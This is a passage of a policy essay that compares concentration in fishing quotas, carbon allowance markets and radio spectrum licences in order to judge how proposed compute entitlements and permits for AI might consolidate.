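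The initial allocation was already lopsided, with three owners controlling 36% of one flounder stock on the first day. In the first five years, the number of boats making fishing trips fell by 37%. Owners of the smallest boats were the most likely to stop fishing and lease out their tonnage, and owners of the largest were the most likely to be able to afford it, so fishing moved to larger boats. Spiegel and colleagues also report that crew jobs fell by an estimated 29% between 2007 and 2015.

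The best-known buyer was Blue Harvest, a subsidiary of the private investment firm Bregal Partners. In 2020 it bought 12 boats and 27 fishing permits for \$25 million. By 2022 it owned 12% of the region's groundfish quota, and nobody outside the company knew how much more it leased. The rules let one owner hold up to 15.5% of the total and set no limit for any single stock. A consulting firm had recommended that figure after finding no sign of market power, but independent reviewers concluded in 2014 that the firm's methods did not meet the standards of economic research. Blue Harvest went bankrupt in 2023, after selling most of its assets. It listed more than 2,200 creditors, including fishermen, shipyards and towns, and told them it probably had nothing left to pay them.

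The New England figures do not show how much of the decline the quotas caused. The fleet lost 14% of its active boats in the three years before the change, or about 5% a year, and the decline sped up to about 9% a year afterwards. But landings and revenue had been falling since the 1980s and continued to fall, and fewer fish would have driven out some boats under any rules.

### Separating the policy from the trend

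Norway offers a better test because it let different groups of boats combine their quotas at different times. Its fishing workforce had been shrinking for generations before the quota rules changed, from about 80,400 people who fished as their main occupation in 1940 to 31,900 in 1970. The coastal cod fleet received individual quotas after the cod stock collapsed in the late 1980s, but a buyer had to keep the seller's boat in service in order to fish its quota, so trading quotas did not remove spare boats. In January 2004 the government began letting owners of boats with a licensed length of 15 metres or more move one boat's quota to another and scrap the first boat. It extended this to boats of 11 to 15 metres in June 2007.

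In *Quota Consolidation in Norwegian Coastal Fisheries*, Abe, Nøstbakken and Wold (2024) compared boats of 15 to 21 metres, which could combine quotas from 2004, with boats of 11 to 15 metres, which could not yet do so. The rates at which the two groups left the register did not differ significantly before 2004, but afterwards the larger boats left faster. Between 2004 and 2006, being allowed to combine quotas made a boat about 11 percentage points more likely to have left, or about 5 points after the economists adjusted for its age, length, cod earnings and the number of boats its owner had. They treat 5 points as the minimum effect.

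The design is good, but it measures something narrower than concentration. An owner had to scrap a boat to move its quota, so some boats left because the rules required it. The data did not link owners from year to year, so the estimate covers boats, not their owners. Some owners of smaller boats may also have delayed leaving in the hope that the government would extend the scheme to them, as it later did. That would make the effect look larger than it was.

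The longer record for owners is descriptive. Their number fell 45%, from 2,483 in 2003 to 1,377 in 2017, and owners with larger boats and bigger catches bought more quota. One comparison suggests that trade made the remaining holdings more unequal. Boats under 11 metres never gained the right to combine quotas, although the state paid some of their owners to scrap them until 2009. The number of these boats also fell sharply, but the Gini coefficient of quota among those that remained was fairly stable, whereas it rose in the other groups after owners could trade.

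All this happened under tight restrictions. Owners who moved quota lost 20% of it to the other boats in the group. The government limited how much quota one boat could hold, barred transfers across county lines until 2016, made transferred quota expire after 20 or 25 years, and did not allow leasing. Abe and colleagues calculate that the HHI was still too low in 2017 to suggest monopoly power, though they could not rule out that large owners had an advantage in particular local markets.

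### New Zealand's inshore and deepwater fleets

New Zealand has fewer restrictions and a longer history. In *Consolidation and control in the New Zealand quota managed inshore fishery*, Stewart, Moriarity and Yandle measured concentration for the 18 most valuable inshore species in the 2017–18 season. They counted companies that share a director as one holder, which matters because a single fisher may own several companies. They separately measured who owned the quota, who caught the fish, and who bought the fish from the boats. By law, the buyers must be licensed receivers, most of which process fish.

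| Species | HHI of quota ownership | HHI of catch | HHI of fish receivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock lobster | 421 | 72 | 1,858 |
| Blue cod | 461 | 125 | 775 |
| Flatfish | 744 | 145 | 1,765 |
| Snapper | 1,050 | 810 | 2,768 |
| Oyster | 1,157 | 1,100 | 4,685 |
| Paua (abalone) | 1,261 | 261 | 1,250 |
| Trevally | 1,388 | 3,209 | 4,154 |

Quota ownership was unconcentrated for all 18 species under the American competition guidelines of 2010, which classed a market as unconcentrated below 1,500 and highly concentrated above 2,500. The European Commission uses a lower threshold of 1,000, according to Abe and colleagues, and ten of the species exceed it. Across the 15 species of finfish, the number of owners had fallen by 54% on average since 1986, even though 57 Māori tribal organisations had received quota in the meantime under a settlement with the government.

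In New Zealand, catching was less concentrated than quota ownership, the reverse of the pattern in the American clam fishery. This was because companies that owned quota relied on independent fishers to use it. The top 2% of owners held 55% of the quota by value, while the top 2% of fishers caught 17% of the fish. The four largest receivers owned 38% of the quota for an average finfish species and caught 13% of the fish themselves, but they received 63% of everything landed.

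They manage this through the yearly catch right, which New Zealand calls the annual catch entitlement. A fisher without quota lands fish with a receiver, who sells the fisher enough of the yearly right to cover the catch. Some of these arrangements have lasted for decades, and both sides benefit. But the receiver can choose who gets the rights. This gives the receiver a lot of power when boats catch the species by accident, because a fisher who lands such fish without a right to them pays a penalty that can make the whole trip unprofitable. A company with most of the rights to one minor species can therefore influence who fishes for the major ones in that area.

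New Zealand limits how much quota a company may own, from 10% for rock lobster to 45% for some deepwater fish, but does not limit the yearly rights. Stewart and colleagues judge that control has not reached a critical level in the inshore fishery, provided that receivers continue to compete for fishers. They also warn that figures for a whole species can hide a local monopoly, since quota for one area cannot be used in another.

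Consolidation has gone much further in New Zealand's deepwater fishery, where the four largest owners held more than 80% of the quota for hoki and orange roughy, the most valuable species. Deepwater boats have to be large enough to stay at sea for long periods in bad weather, whereas many inshore boats have a crew of two or three. Both fleets operate under the same quota law, so the difference in concentration is good evidence that quota consolidates where large operators have lower costs. The comparison is imperfect because a few big companies already dominated the deepwater fleet and its ownership limits are looser.

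### Iceland and its limits

The same split exists in Iceland. Byrne found that concentration was highest for species that swim in large shoals, such as herring and capelin, which a fleet of 18 very large ships caught in 2019. For several species, ownership had reached levels that economists associate with market power. Concentration was lower for cod and haddock, which more than a thousand smaller boats also catch. Byrne also found that the largest companies spread their cod, haddock and saithe quota over many boats, and that no single boat came near the legal limits. Savings from fuller boats therefore cannot justify letting a company own as much as the limits permit.

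Over the whole system, the ten largest companies owned 24% of the quota in 1991 and now own 57.7%, according to Matís' *Cross-ownership in the Icelandic seafood industry*, from an Icelandic food research institute. The twenty largest own 76.8%. The HHI gives a much milder impression. In the 2025–26 season 377 companies owned boats with quota, and the five largest held between 4.18% and 9.16% each, according to Icelandic Times' *Four Hundred Thousand Million*. From those figures, the HHI must lie between about 270 and 530, well below any threshold for concern. (Matís's share for the top ten is slightly higher than those holdings allow, so it may come from a different year or count related companies together.)

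Iceland introduced limits on quota ownership in 1998, on grounds of competition and equality, and raised them in 2002. No company may hold more than 12% of the total quota by value. In January 2023 the largest holder, Brim, had 11.34%, according to the Directorate of Fisheries' *Combined catch share* (2023).

But the law does not add two companies' quotas together if one owns less than half of the other. A company at the 12% limit could buy 49% of another company also at the limit, and both would still comply. Matís describes clusters of companies that have formed this way, with ties that outsiders cannot fully trace. In spring 2025 the fisheries ministry proposed counting holdings together once one company owned 20% of another. The draft drew heavy criticism and has gone no further, according to Matís. Iceland's competition authority, Samkeppniseftirlitið (2025), commented on draft legislation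 that used a narrower test, treating companies as connected when one controls the other in the sense of competition law.

Byrne calls the limits a ratchet because governments find it easier to raise them than to lower them. By the time a limit binds, companies have built their businesses around the quota they own, and many paid the market price for it.

Consolidation in Iceland was slow, which is puzzling if spare boats are so expensive. The fleet's tonnage did not begin to fall until about 2008. Byrne suggests that one reason is the rapid rise in the value of quota during the 1990s and 2000s, which gave owners who might have sold an incentive to wait.

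### Who gained and who lost

Defenders of tradable quotas point to lower costs and the end of the race to fish. Byrne concluded that Iceland's fleet had become considerably more efficient and compared well with other Nordic fleets, but added that nobody had yet done a comprehensive evaluation. The benefits for marine life are less certain, and a strict limit on the total catch protects fish regardless of who owns the shares. Spiegel and colleagues cite a study in which boats threw away 31% less unwanted catch within five years of a quota scheme, while the amount of fish in the water changed little.

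Critics mostly accept that costs fell and focus on how other people were affected. Edvardsson, Păstrăv and Benediktsson (2018), in *Mapping the geographical consolidation of fishing activities in Iceland*, tracked landings at 83 Icelandic harbours from 1982 to 2014. For cod and other bottom-dwelling fish, the Gini coefficient of landings across harbours rose from 0.64 to 0.76. Keflavík was the largest harbour for these fish in its region in 1982, but it received only 4,815 tonnes in 2014, while Reykjavík received almost 77,000. Quota owners could sell to companies elsewhere, and several villages lost most of their quota. Bíldudalur partly recovered through fish farming, but Raufarhöfn and Grímsey have fewer alternatives.

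Quotas do not fully explain this either. The catch of bottom-dwelling fish fell by a third over the same period, and Edvardsson and colleagues had no harbours outside the quota system to compare with. Landings of shrimp and other shellfish became slightly less concentrated under the same rules.

Newcomers face high entry prices. Permits for New England groundfish sell for more than \$400,000. A fisherman in the Gulf of Mexico estimated for Spiegel and colleagues that an income of \$150,000 a year would require \$2 million of quota. Lower costs make each tonne more profitable, and buyers bid up the price of quota until it absorbs most of that profit. The gain therefore goes mainly to the people who received shares at the start. Later buyers pay for the efficiency in advance, and crew members without quota may earn less and have more trouble finding work. Shareholders can collect the rent without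 going to sea, except in schemes such as Alaska's halibut fishery, where most owners must be on board.

Much of the argument about fishing quotas is therefore about the initial allocation. If surfclam regulators had given shares to captains and crews as well as boat owners, the same boats might still have left the fishery, but the people who lost their jobs would have had shares to sell.

### What carries over to compute

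An equal entitlement would avoid that failure because everybody would hold a share. But people born after the first distribution would be in the newcomers' position unless the scheme issued them shares too.

Use of compute would probably concentrate as use of clam quota did. A person with 21 chip-hours a year has far less than a training run needs, just as 50 tonnes of quota are too few to fill a boat. Nearly everybody would have a reason to lease out their entitlements, and a register of owners would not show those leases. Companies that own data centres and models also closely resemble New Zealand's fish receivers, and could control a great deal of compute without owning many entitlements.

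The pressure to sell the share itself would be weaker, however. A small fisher's quota usually comes with a boat that costs money every year, and when the catch limit falls the owner may have to sell. A compute share costs nothing to keep. The total amount of compute is also growing, whereas Iceland's cod fishers had to divide a smaller catch. A holder who expects that growth to continue has a reason to wait, as Iceland's quota owners did, unless debts force a sale. A company that wants more compute can also order chips, although supply is tight, while a fishing company can only get a larger share of the cod from another holder.

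Consolidation is also harder when there are more holders. The 25 largest firms in Iceland increased their share of the quota from 39% to 74% between 2001 and 2014, according to research that Edvardsson and colleagues cite. If everyone in the world held an equal compute entitlement, 25 firms would have to buy out about 6 billion people to reach the same share. That would be hard through individual sales, but much easier if people had already signed their shares over to a few managers.

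## Carbon allowances: wide use, few intermediaries

A fishing quota lets its holder catch a certain tonnage of fish every year, but a carbon allowance can be used only once. In a cap-and-trade scheme, a government limits total emissions and issues one allowance for each tonne within the limit, either by auction or for free. Companies and investors then trade the allowances. At the end of each period, every company in the scheme must surrender one allowance for each tonne it emitted, and the government cancels the surrendered allowances. A company with too few pays a heavy penalty.

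### Why allowances return to the companies that emit

Suppose ten power stations each emit 10 tonnes a year, the government issues 100 allowances, and an investment fund buys them all. The HHI of ownership is then 10,000. But the fund has no emissions of its own, so it can make money only by selling to the power stations. It may charge them a lot, since a station without allowances must cut its emissions or pay the penalty. By the deadline, each station holds ten allowances and the HHI is 1,000. Once the stations surrender their allowances, nobody holds any, and the fund would have to outbid everyone again for the next year's 100.

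Most schemes also let holders keep unused allowances for later years, which is called banking. Banking steadies the price, because companies can save allowances while they are cheap, but it also makes hoarding possible. If the stations cut their emissions to 8 tonnes each, 20 of the 100 allowances are left over. A fund could hold those 20 without leaving any station short, but if it held 30, the stations would have only 70 allowances for 80 tonnes and would have to buy ten from the fund at almost any price. The danger therefore depends on whether one holder has more than the surplus, so a small share can be more dangerous when few allowances are spare than a large share when many are.

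### Who buys in the European Union

The EU scheme covers more than 10,000 installations, such as power stations and steelworks. But only 47 firms took part in its auctions in 2025, according to *EU carbon markets 2026* (2026), the yearly report by ESMA, the EU's financial-markets regulator. Ten of them bought almost 90% of the 589 million allowances on sale, about the same share as in previous years. Firms with no emissions to cover bought 77%, and financial firms alone bought 46%.

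Those shares cover only the auctions. Governments gave companies another 492 million allowances for free, so the ten largest bidders got about half of the year's new supply.

Trading after the auctions is also concentrated. Banks and investment firms accounted for 62% of the 13.8 billion tonnes traded in 2025. But that volume is about 13 times a year's emissions, so the same tonne must have been traded many times, often through contracts that ended without delivery. A bank that buys and sells an allowance on the same day adds to the volume twice but no longer holds the allowance.

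Many of the large bidders buy for other companies. A factory that needs a few thousand allowances once a year has little reason to train staff to bid for them, so it orders them from a bank. The bank buys at auction and sells the factory a futures contract, a promise to deliver on a set date at a price agreed now. Say the bank pays €74, the average price in 2025, and promises delivery in December for €76. If the price then doubles, the bank still receives €76, so it has no reason to push the price up, however many allowances it holds.

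A firm that wants to corner the market buys allowances and also contracts that oblige other traders to deliver more. When the delivery date comes, the only allowances those traders can buy are the ones the firm owns.

The two strategies lead to different contract positions. On an average day in 2025, banks and investment firms had promised to deliver 423 million more allowances than others had promised to them. Companies with emissions and other non-financial firms were due to receive 368 million more than they owed. Investment funds were due to receive 48 million, although they made up 425 of the 917 firms with positions. As a group, then, the banks were passing allowances on to the companies that needed them.

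Sector totals could still hide one firm that was betting on a shortage, and they leave out allowances that firms simply keep in their accounts. ESMA found no significant problem with the market's integrity, but it complained, as it had in its two previous reports, that the EU's registry of allowances often lacks the standard codes that identify companies. This makes it harder to tell who is behind an account, in a market that thieves and tax fraudsters have exploited before.

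### Who holds allowances in the north-eastern United States

The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI) limits carbon dioxide emissions from power stations in a group of eastern American states (ten in 2025). It offers better evidence on ownership because its registry gives each allowance a serial number, and the states pay a consultancy, Potomac Economics, to monitor who holds the allowances.

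The duty to surrender allowances strongly pulls them back to users. According to the *Annual Report on the Market for RGGI CO2 Allowances* (2025) by Potomac Economics, the market monitor, investors with no emissions held 28% of all allowances in circulation at the start of 2025 and bought 42% of those sold at auction during the year. By the end of the year they held 2%. They had sold 66 million more allowances to other holders, mostly power companies, than they had bought from them.

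Potomac Economics classifies power companies by forecasting how many allowances each will need and looking at how many it holds and to whom it sells. A company that holds far more than it needs and often sells to unrelated firms counts as an investor, even though it has emissions of its own. The rest are "compliance-oriented". These labels change as firms change their behaviour. Potomac Economics' *Report on the Secondary Market for RGGI CO2 Allowances* (2026) attributes 125 million of the 175 million allowances in circulation at the end of 2025, or 71%, to compliance-oriented firms. The annual report puts their holdings at 135 million, or 77%, because it uses the labels from the start of the year.

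The share held by compliance-oriented firms depends even more on the date than on how firms are labelled. It was only 37% in mid-2024, according to Potomac Economics' *Secondary Market Report* (2024), and 67% at the end of March 2026, according to the following quarter's *Report on the Secondary Market for RGGI CO2 Allowances* (2026). Shortly before the 2024 figure, power companies had surrendered allowances for the three years to 2023. This probably explains much of the gap, since surrendering allowances reduces their holdings but not investors'.

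Ownership among users is concentrated because electricity generation is concentrated. Three companies account for 39% of the expected demand for allowances, and ten account for 73%. Potomac Economics regards it as a sign of a healthy market when companies' holdings are in line with their expected demand.

One firm does not fit that pattern. The ten largest investors held 23% of all allowances at the end of 2025, about 40 million, and nearly all of these belonged to that firm. It must have emissions of its own, because investors with no emissions held only about 4 million in total. The market's total surplus was then 48 million, so the firm held most of it.

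Potomac Economics looked into the position and found no evidence that hoarding was a significant concern. It does not publish the firm's name or reasons for holding so much. The other figures support the conclusion for the end of 2025, when compliance-oriented firms held 135 million allowances against obligations of 123 million. As a group, they could have complied without buying from the large holder, but the margin was not wide and individual companies may have been short.

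Prices have since risen steeply. The average auction price was \$21.81 in 2025, and the June 2026 auction price was \$35 (RGGI, 2026). The price reached \$37.65 in September, according to *Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative's September auction raises over \$1 billion* (Courtin, Goodman and Brindle, 2026), written for the Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group. The June auction had 55 bidders, and Potomac Economics' *Market Monitor Report for Auction 72* (2026) found no material evidence of collusion or manipulation.

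All this happened while the market had more allowances than it needed. In May the states put the surplus at about 60 million, according to a statement from RGGI. Owners have a good reason not to sell it, because the limit on emissions will fall from about 70 million tons in 2027 to 9 million in 2037. Those figures exclude Virginia, which rejoined in July 2026. Banking is meant to let owners save allowances for the years when the limit is lower, but saving is hard to tell from hoarding because both keep allowances off the market.

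### Limits on buying and holding

RGGI lets one bidder, together with its affiliates, buy at most 25% of the allowances in an auction. In June 2026 that was 4.6 million of 18.3 million, so four bidders could have bought everything. The limit applies to each auction separately, so it slows a determined buyer but doesn't stop one. A firm that bought the maximum at every auction in 2025 would have acquired about 17 million allowances, and could then have bought more from other holders.

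California also limits how many allowances a company may hold. Its regulation sets the limit, H, from the year's total supply, B:

H = 0.1 × 25 million + 0.025 × (B − 25 million)

The holding limit H is 10% of the first 25 million allowances and 2.5% of the rest, so the permitted share shrinks as the market grows. If the state issues 225 million allowances, H is 2.5 million + 5 million = 7.5 million, or 3.3% of the supply. Applied to RGGI's 2025 cap of 81.3 million tons, the formula would give a holding limit of 3.9 million, about a tenth of what RGGI's largest investor held.

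That comparison is a little unfair, because California exempts allowances that a company needs for its own emissions if the company moves them to an account from which it can only surrender them. A large power company can therefore own many allowances for use but few for resale. Auction purchase limits differ in a similar way, at 25% for most companies that have emissions and 4% for investors that have none.

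### Did anyone move the price?

A large holding shows only that a firm could move the price. The clearest evidence of firms doing so comes from southern California, where a permit trading scheme for nitrogen oxides, which cause smog, has operated around Los Angeles since 1994. Kolstad and Wolak (2003), in *Using Environmental Emissions Permit Prices to Raise Electricity Prices*, studied the scheme during the state's electricity crisis of 2000 and 2001. They found that some electricity generators paid more for permits than other buyers did. A generator could benefit from this by using its high permit costs to justify a higher price for all the power it sold.

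In the first phase of the EU scheme, from 2005 to 2007, power companies received most of their allowances free, but electricity prices still rose with the allowance price. A company with enough free allowances therefore gained when allowances became more expensive. Hintermann (2017), in *Market Power in Emission Permit Markets*, found that the holdings of the largest power companies were consistent with an attempt to keep the allowance price up. The pattern does not prove intent, because a company unsure of its future emissions might also have held extra allowances as insurance.

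Evidence from the American market for sulphur dioxide permits is more reassuring. A few large electricity companies held big stocks of permits in the 1990s. Liski and Montero (2011), in *Market Power in an Exhaustible Resource Market*, concluded that these companies had little scope to exploit their holdings, because they had received fewer permits than they would need over the life of the scheme. They would have to buy more later, so they would gain nothing from a high price.

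Evidence from Los Angeles also supports Montgomery's result that the first distribution of permits does not affect who finally uses them. The Los Angeles scheme assigned plants at random to one of two permit cycles, which made some allocations larger than others by chance. Fowlie and Perloff (2013), in *Distributing Pollution Rights in Cap-and-Trade Programs*, used these differences to compare plants and found no significant effect of the allocation on emissions.

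What worries economists most, then, is a permit trader that also has power in another market, as the largest AI companies do.

### Two proposals for compute permits

In an article for the World Economic Forum, Christoph, in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, proposes permits for the largest training runs. A regulator would decide which runs are high-stakes, mainly by how much compute they use, and limit the total compute for them. Developers would buy permits and could trade them. Independent evaluators would score each developer's safeguards, and the score would set a multiplier:

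permits needed = compute used × risk multiplier

For a run that uses 100 units, a careful developer with a multiplier of 0.8 would need 80 permits, while a careless one with a multiplier of 1.5 would need 150. Random audits and rising penalties would enforce the rule.

The multiplier gives developers a financial reason to invest in safety, but it also loosens the limit. A thousand permits would cover 1,250 units of compute at a multiplier of 0.8 and 667 at 1.5. Christoph accepts that developers might split a run into smaller pieces to stay below the threshold. The market would also have few traders, because only a handful of companies train the most capable models. Each would be large enough to affect the permit price, as in Hahn's model of a dominant trader.

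Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, would leave training alone and limit inference, the running of finished models for customers. Their main aims are to cut energy use and to help small companies and academics compete. Companies above a certain size would receive free allowances each year and could use, sell or bank them. Each company's allocation would be

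allowances = recent compute use × benchmark energy per operation × adjustment factor

The adjustment factor lets the regulator reward clean energy or penalise bad conduct. With a factor of 1, a company that uses 20% less energy per operation than the benchmark could run 1.25 times its recent compute, or sell the spare allowances. A company that uses 25% more energy than the benchmark could run only 0.8 times its recent compute, and would have to buy allowances to run the rest.

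Bornstein and Bedi prove that companies would use less compute under this system. In their model, a company's losses from poor performance fall as 1/x^k when it uses x units of compute. Each unit costs a to run, and an allowance for one unit costs b. The company's best choice is

x = (k / (a + b))^(1/(k+1))

Without the scheme, b is zero, so with k = 1 and a = 0.01 the company uses 10 units. If b rises to 0.01, it uses 7.1 units, or 29% less. The company's own allocation is not in the formula, so the number of free allowances affects its income but not its use of compute, as Montgomery's result implies.

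The proof assumes a positive allowance price, but the price would depend on the market. If regulators issued more allowances than companies needed, b would fall to zero and so would the saving. This happened in the first phase of the EU scheme, where allowances were almost worthless by 2007. Basing allocations on recent use creates another problem, because a company that runs more compute this year gets more allowances next year.

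Bornstein and Bedi expect small, efficient companies to earn money by selling their surplus. But the largest companies may well be the efficient ones. Bornstein and Bedi report that Google cut its emissions per prompt more than thirtyfold. If large companies beat the benchmark by more than small ones do, the money would go to the large companies instead.

Bornstein and Bedi also consider giving every company the same number of allowances. They reject the idea because a company like OpenAI would have to turn away users while a small one had plenty to spare. Trade would solve much of that problem, since OpenAI could buy the small company's spare allowances. The stronger objection is that an equal split would transfer money from the companies that need the most allowances to the rest, and Bornstein and Bedi fear that AI companies would move abroad to avoid the cost.

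An equal entitlement for every person would be designed to make that transfer. Under both permit proposals, ordinary people would have nothing to sell. Christoph's auctions would raise money for governments, which could spend it on audits and on countries with little AI infrastructure. Free allowances would mostly go to companies that already run a lot of compute.

Permits and entitlements also give their holders different kinds of power. A permit allows a company to run machines it may already own, so anyone who hoards permits can stop a rival from using its own chips. An entitlement is a claim on compute that somebody else runs, so someone who bought up entitlements would collect that compute or the income from it, but could not stop a competitor from running its own data centre.

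Carbon markets are a better guide to yearly allotments than to standing shares. Allotments expire, so a broker with millions of them would have to pass them on quickly, much as banks do with carbon allowances. The buyer of a standing share would face no deadline to sell it.

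## Radio spectrum: licences won by lottery or reserved for small holders, then resold

A radio licence is closer to a standing share than a carbon allowance is, because transmitting does not use it up. It lets its holder transmit on certain frequencies in a certain area, usually for ten or fifteen years, and regulators nearly always renew it if the holder has put it to use. According to an article for the Cato Institute, American licences used to specify the service and the technology as well, so a television station could not switch its frequencies to mobile phones. The regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), has since loosened most of those rules for mobile licences, and holders can sell or lease their licences with its consent.

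Since the 1960s the FCC has reserved some licences for schools, given others away by lottery and sold others to small firms at a discount. Large carriers ended up with most of the airwaves each time, but some original holders did much better than others.

### Why neighbouring licences are worth more together

A customer who drives out of a carrier's licensed area needs a network on the other side. A carrier with only one area has to pay its neighbours to carry those calls, and it spreads the cost of billing and advertising over fewer customers. Neighbouring frequencies also work better together. One 10 MHz block can send data to a phone faster than a single 5 MHz block, and wastes less space on the gaps that keep signals apart. (Modern phones can combine separate blocks, but this makes the equipment more complicated.)

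Suppose ten adjoining licences are each worth \$5 million to a stand-alone operator, and all ten are worth \$100 million as one network. Combining them could benefit both the buyer and every seller. If nine licences are worth \$80 million together, a buyer who already has nine would pay up to \$20 million for the tenth, four times its stand-alone value. Every owner therefore wants to sell last, so putting a network together can take years even when nobody wants to keep a licence. Montgomery's result, that the first distribution does not affect final use, assumes that this kind of bargaining has no transaction costs.

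### The cellular lotteries

The FCC divided the country into 734 cellular markets, 306 metropolitan and 428 rural, and created two licences in each. It reserved one for local telephone companies and opened the other to outsiders. For the 30 largest cities, it held hearings to decide which outsider would serve the public best. The hearings were slow, and in 1984 it switched to lotteries for the other markets. Congress did not allow auctions until 1993. In *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users*, Hazlett asks why the government tried lotteries first when auctions had obvious advantages.

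Quello, an FCC commissioner, opposed using lotteries where firms had already applied for a hearing. He pointed out that entering a lottery took far less work than preparing for a hearing, and wrote that firms that had prepared for hearings had paid to "speculate in ping-pong balls". The FCC received nearly 400,000 applications, or more than 500 per market. To reduce their risk, some applicants formed groups and agreed before the draw that a winner would share its stake with the other members.

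Lottery winners first received a construction permit and got the licence only after meeting the permit's conditions, as Guy, a federal judge, explained in a later case. The FCC had held a lottery for every market by 1991, but in some rural areas it disqualified the winner and never awarded the licence (FCC, 2002). It later found that the average time from application to licence had been 720 days with hearings, 412 days with lotteries for leftover areas and 233 days with auctions.

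Many winners had no intention of running a phone company. One group won the licence for Cape Cod in December 1989 and soon sold it to Southwestern Bell, a regional telephone company, for about \$41 million. Disappointed applicants later sued over seven licences that the FCC had left unassigned after a 1988 lottery, in places such as Barnes, North Dakota, and Polk, Arkansas. They put the total value at \$148 million, according to RCR Wireless, or about \$21 million each. With 500 applicants per market, one application for such a licence was worth about \$42,000 in hindsight. The Commerce Department estimated that all the cellular licences the government had given away were worth about \$46 billion.

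McCaw Cellular was the main buyer, acquiring licences and part-stakes from winners through the 1980s. In 1990 it paid more than \$3 billion for control of LIN Broadcasting, which had licences in several of the largest cities. AT&T bought McCaw in 1994 for about \$11.5 billion, ten years after the FCC adopted lotteries. Meanwhile, the regional telephone companies bought licences to add to the ones they had received in their home areas. In 2004 Cingular, a joint venture of two of those companies, bought AT&T's wireless business for \$41 billion, and the combined company later took the AT&T name. So it took about ten years to gather the scattered licences into large groups and another ten for those groups to merge into national networks.

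Some licence areas were not worth combining into larger holdings. The FCC took back areas that winners had left without service for five years and auctioned 14 of them for a total of \$1.8 million (RCR Wireless, *FCC's Auction of 14 Unserved Cellular Areas Nets \$1.8 Million*).

Unlike an equal entitlement, a lottery gives one person the whole licence, so a buyer has to negotiate only once and the seller has good reason to hire a lawyer. If the FCC had split the Cape Cod licence among 500 applicants, each would have held about \$82,000 worth, and the buyer would have had to reach a deal with all of them. Compute entitlements worth \$43 to \$75 a year are far too small to bargain over individually.

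### The schools' band

In 1963 the FCC set aside frequencies around 2.5 GHz so that schools, universities and religious bodies could broadcast lessons. Few of them filled their channels, and from 1983 the FCC let them lease the spare capacity to companies. The frequencies became valuable in the 2000s, when they proved well suited to mobile internet. Clearwire, a wireless company, collected leases across the country, and the FCC eventually allowed terms of up to 30 years. Sprint bought Clearwire in 2013, and T-Mobile bought Sprint in 2020.

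By 2019 about 1,300 educational bodies held some 2,200 licences, and Sprint leased most of them. These leases and commercial licences in the same band gave Sprint about 160 of the band's 194 MHz (82%) in the 100 largest markets. The HHI of control over the band in those markets was therefore at least 6,700, even though ownership of the educational licences was spread across the country. Clam quota similarly stayed with small firms that leased it out.

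The terms of the leases were mostly private. A school typically received regular payments and sometimes equipment or service, and the rules required it to keep at least 5% of the capacity for education. Two non-profit licence holders used their share to sell internet access at around \$10 a month to schools, libraries and poor households. The non-profits owned their licences but did not run the network, so when Sprint planned to shut down the old Clearwire network in 2015, they had to go to court to keep those customers connected.

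In July 2019 the FCC abolished the rule that only educational bodies could hold these licences, along with the duty to use them for education, so schools could now sell them to commercial buyers. But many schools had signed leases that would run for years and gave the carrier the right to match any outside offer, which discourages other buyers from making one. WCO Spectrum, an investment firm, began bidding for licences that T-Mobile leased, and in 2023 T-Mobile sued it, alleging that the offers were a sham meant to make T-Mobile overpay.

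The FCC auctioned the unassigned parts of the band in 2022. T-Mobile won 7,156 of the 7,872 licences sold, or 91%, for about \$304 million. It already controlled the rest of the band in many of those places, so the unassigned parts were worth more to it than to anyone else.

The 2019 change cannot explain the concentration, because one carrier already controlled most of the band through long leases, under a rule that barred it from owning any educational licences. A ban on selling compute shares would have the same weakness if long leases stayed legal.

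### Discounts for small businesses

When Congress authorised auctions in 1993, it also told the FCC to spread licences among a wide variety of applicants, including small businesses. The FCC reserved some licences for smaller firms and gave them bidding credits. With a 25% credit, a firm that wins with a bid of \$100 million pays \$75 million.

To stop small firms from simply passing the discount on to a large carrier, the FCC made them repay it if they sold too soon to a buyer that did not qualify. The repayment fell in steps, here for the \$25 million discount in the example:

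| Year of sale | Share of discount repaid | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 100% | \$25 million |
| 3 | 75% | \$18.75 million |
| 4 | 50% | \$12.5 million |
| 5 | 25% | \$6.25 million |
| 6 or later | None | \$0 |

A patient seller could therefore keep all of it. In 2006 the FCC extended the schedule to ten years, but a federal appeals court threw out the extension in 2010 because the FCC had not given proper notice, and the five-year schedule returned.

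Two cases account for a large part of the spending by discounted bidders. In the first, the FCC reserved a block of mobile licences for smaller firms in 1996 and let them pay most of the price over ten years. NextWave, a start-up, bid \$4.7 billion, 46% of the \$10.2 billion total. It went bankrupt in 1998. The FCC cancelled the licences and auctioned them again, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2003 that the bankruptcy code had protected them. NextWave returned some of them to the FCC and sold most of the others to two of the largest carriers, Cingular for \$1.4 billion and Verizon for \$3 billion. By then the airwaves had been largely idle for most of a decade.

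In the second case, a large company backed the small ones from the start. Two new firms, Northstar and SNR, won 44% of the licences (702 of 1,611) in an auction that ended in 2015. They bid \$13.3 billion and claimed \$3.3 billion in credits as very small businesses. Dish, a satellite-television company, held 85% of the equity in each. The FCC decided that Dish controlled both and refused the credits, and the two firms gave up some licences rather than pay full price for them all. Both are now wholly owned subsidiaries of EchoStar, Dish's parent, according to the FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026) on EchoStar's sale to SpaceX. SpaceX is buying some of their licences.

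The credits also cost the public money whether or not they work. Hazlett and Muñoz (2009), in *A welfare analysis of spectrum allocation policies*, compare 28 national mobile markets and argue that governments should judge spectrum policy by its effect on phone customers, not by auction revenue. By that test, a discount is worthwhile only if it creates another competitor, and neither NextWave nor the two Dish partners became one.

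### From a cap to a case-by-case screen

From 1994 the FCC let one company hold at most 45 MHz of the 180 MHz then available for mobile phones in any area. This 25% limit meant that each area could support at least four networks. The FCC raised the limit to 55 MHz in rural areas in 1999 and everywhere in 2001, and abolished it at the start of 2003. Carriers had argued that they needed more spectrum for data services, and the FCC preferred to examine deals one by one.

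The FCC now uses a screen, which flags deals for closer study instead of forbidding them. According to its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026) on the AT&T sale, the screen flags any county where the buyer would hold about a third of suitable spectrum, currently 385 of 1,123 MHz. The FCC examines deals for frequencies below 1 GHz more strictly, because those signals travel furthest and pass through walls best. The threshold there is 68 of 204 MHz.

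The old cap barred a company from holding more than a quarter of the spectrum. Today a company that reaches a third faces closer review by the FCC, which says its screens "are not a hard cap".

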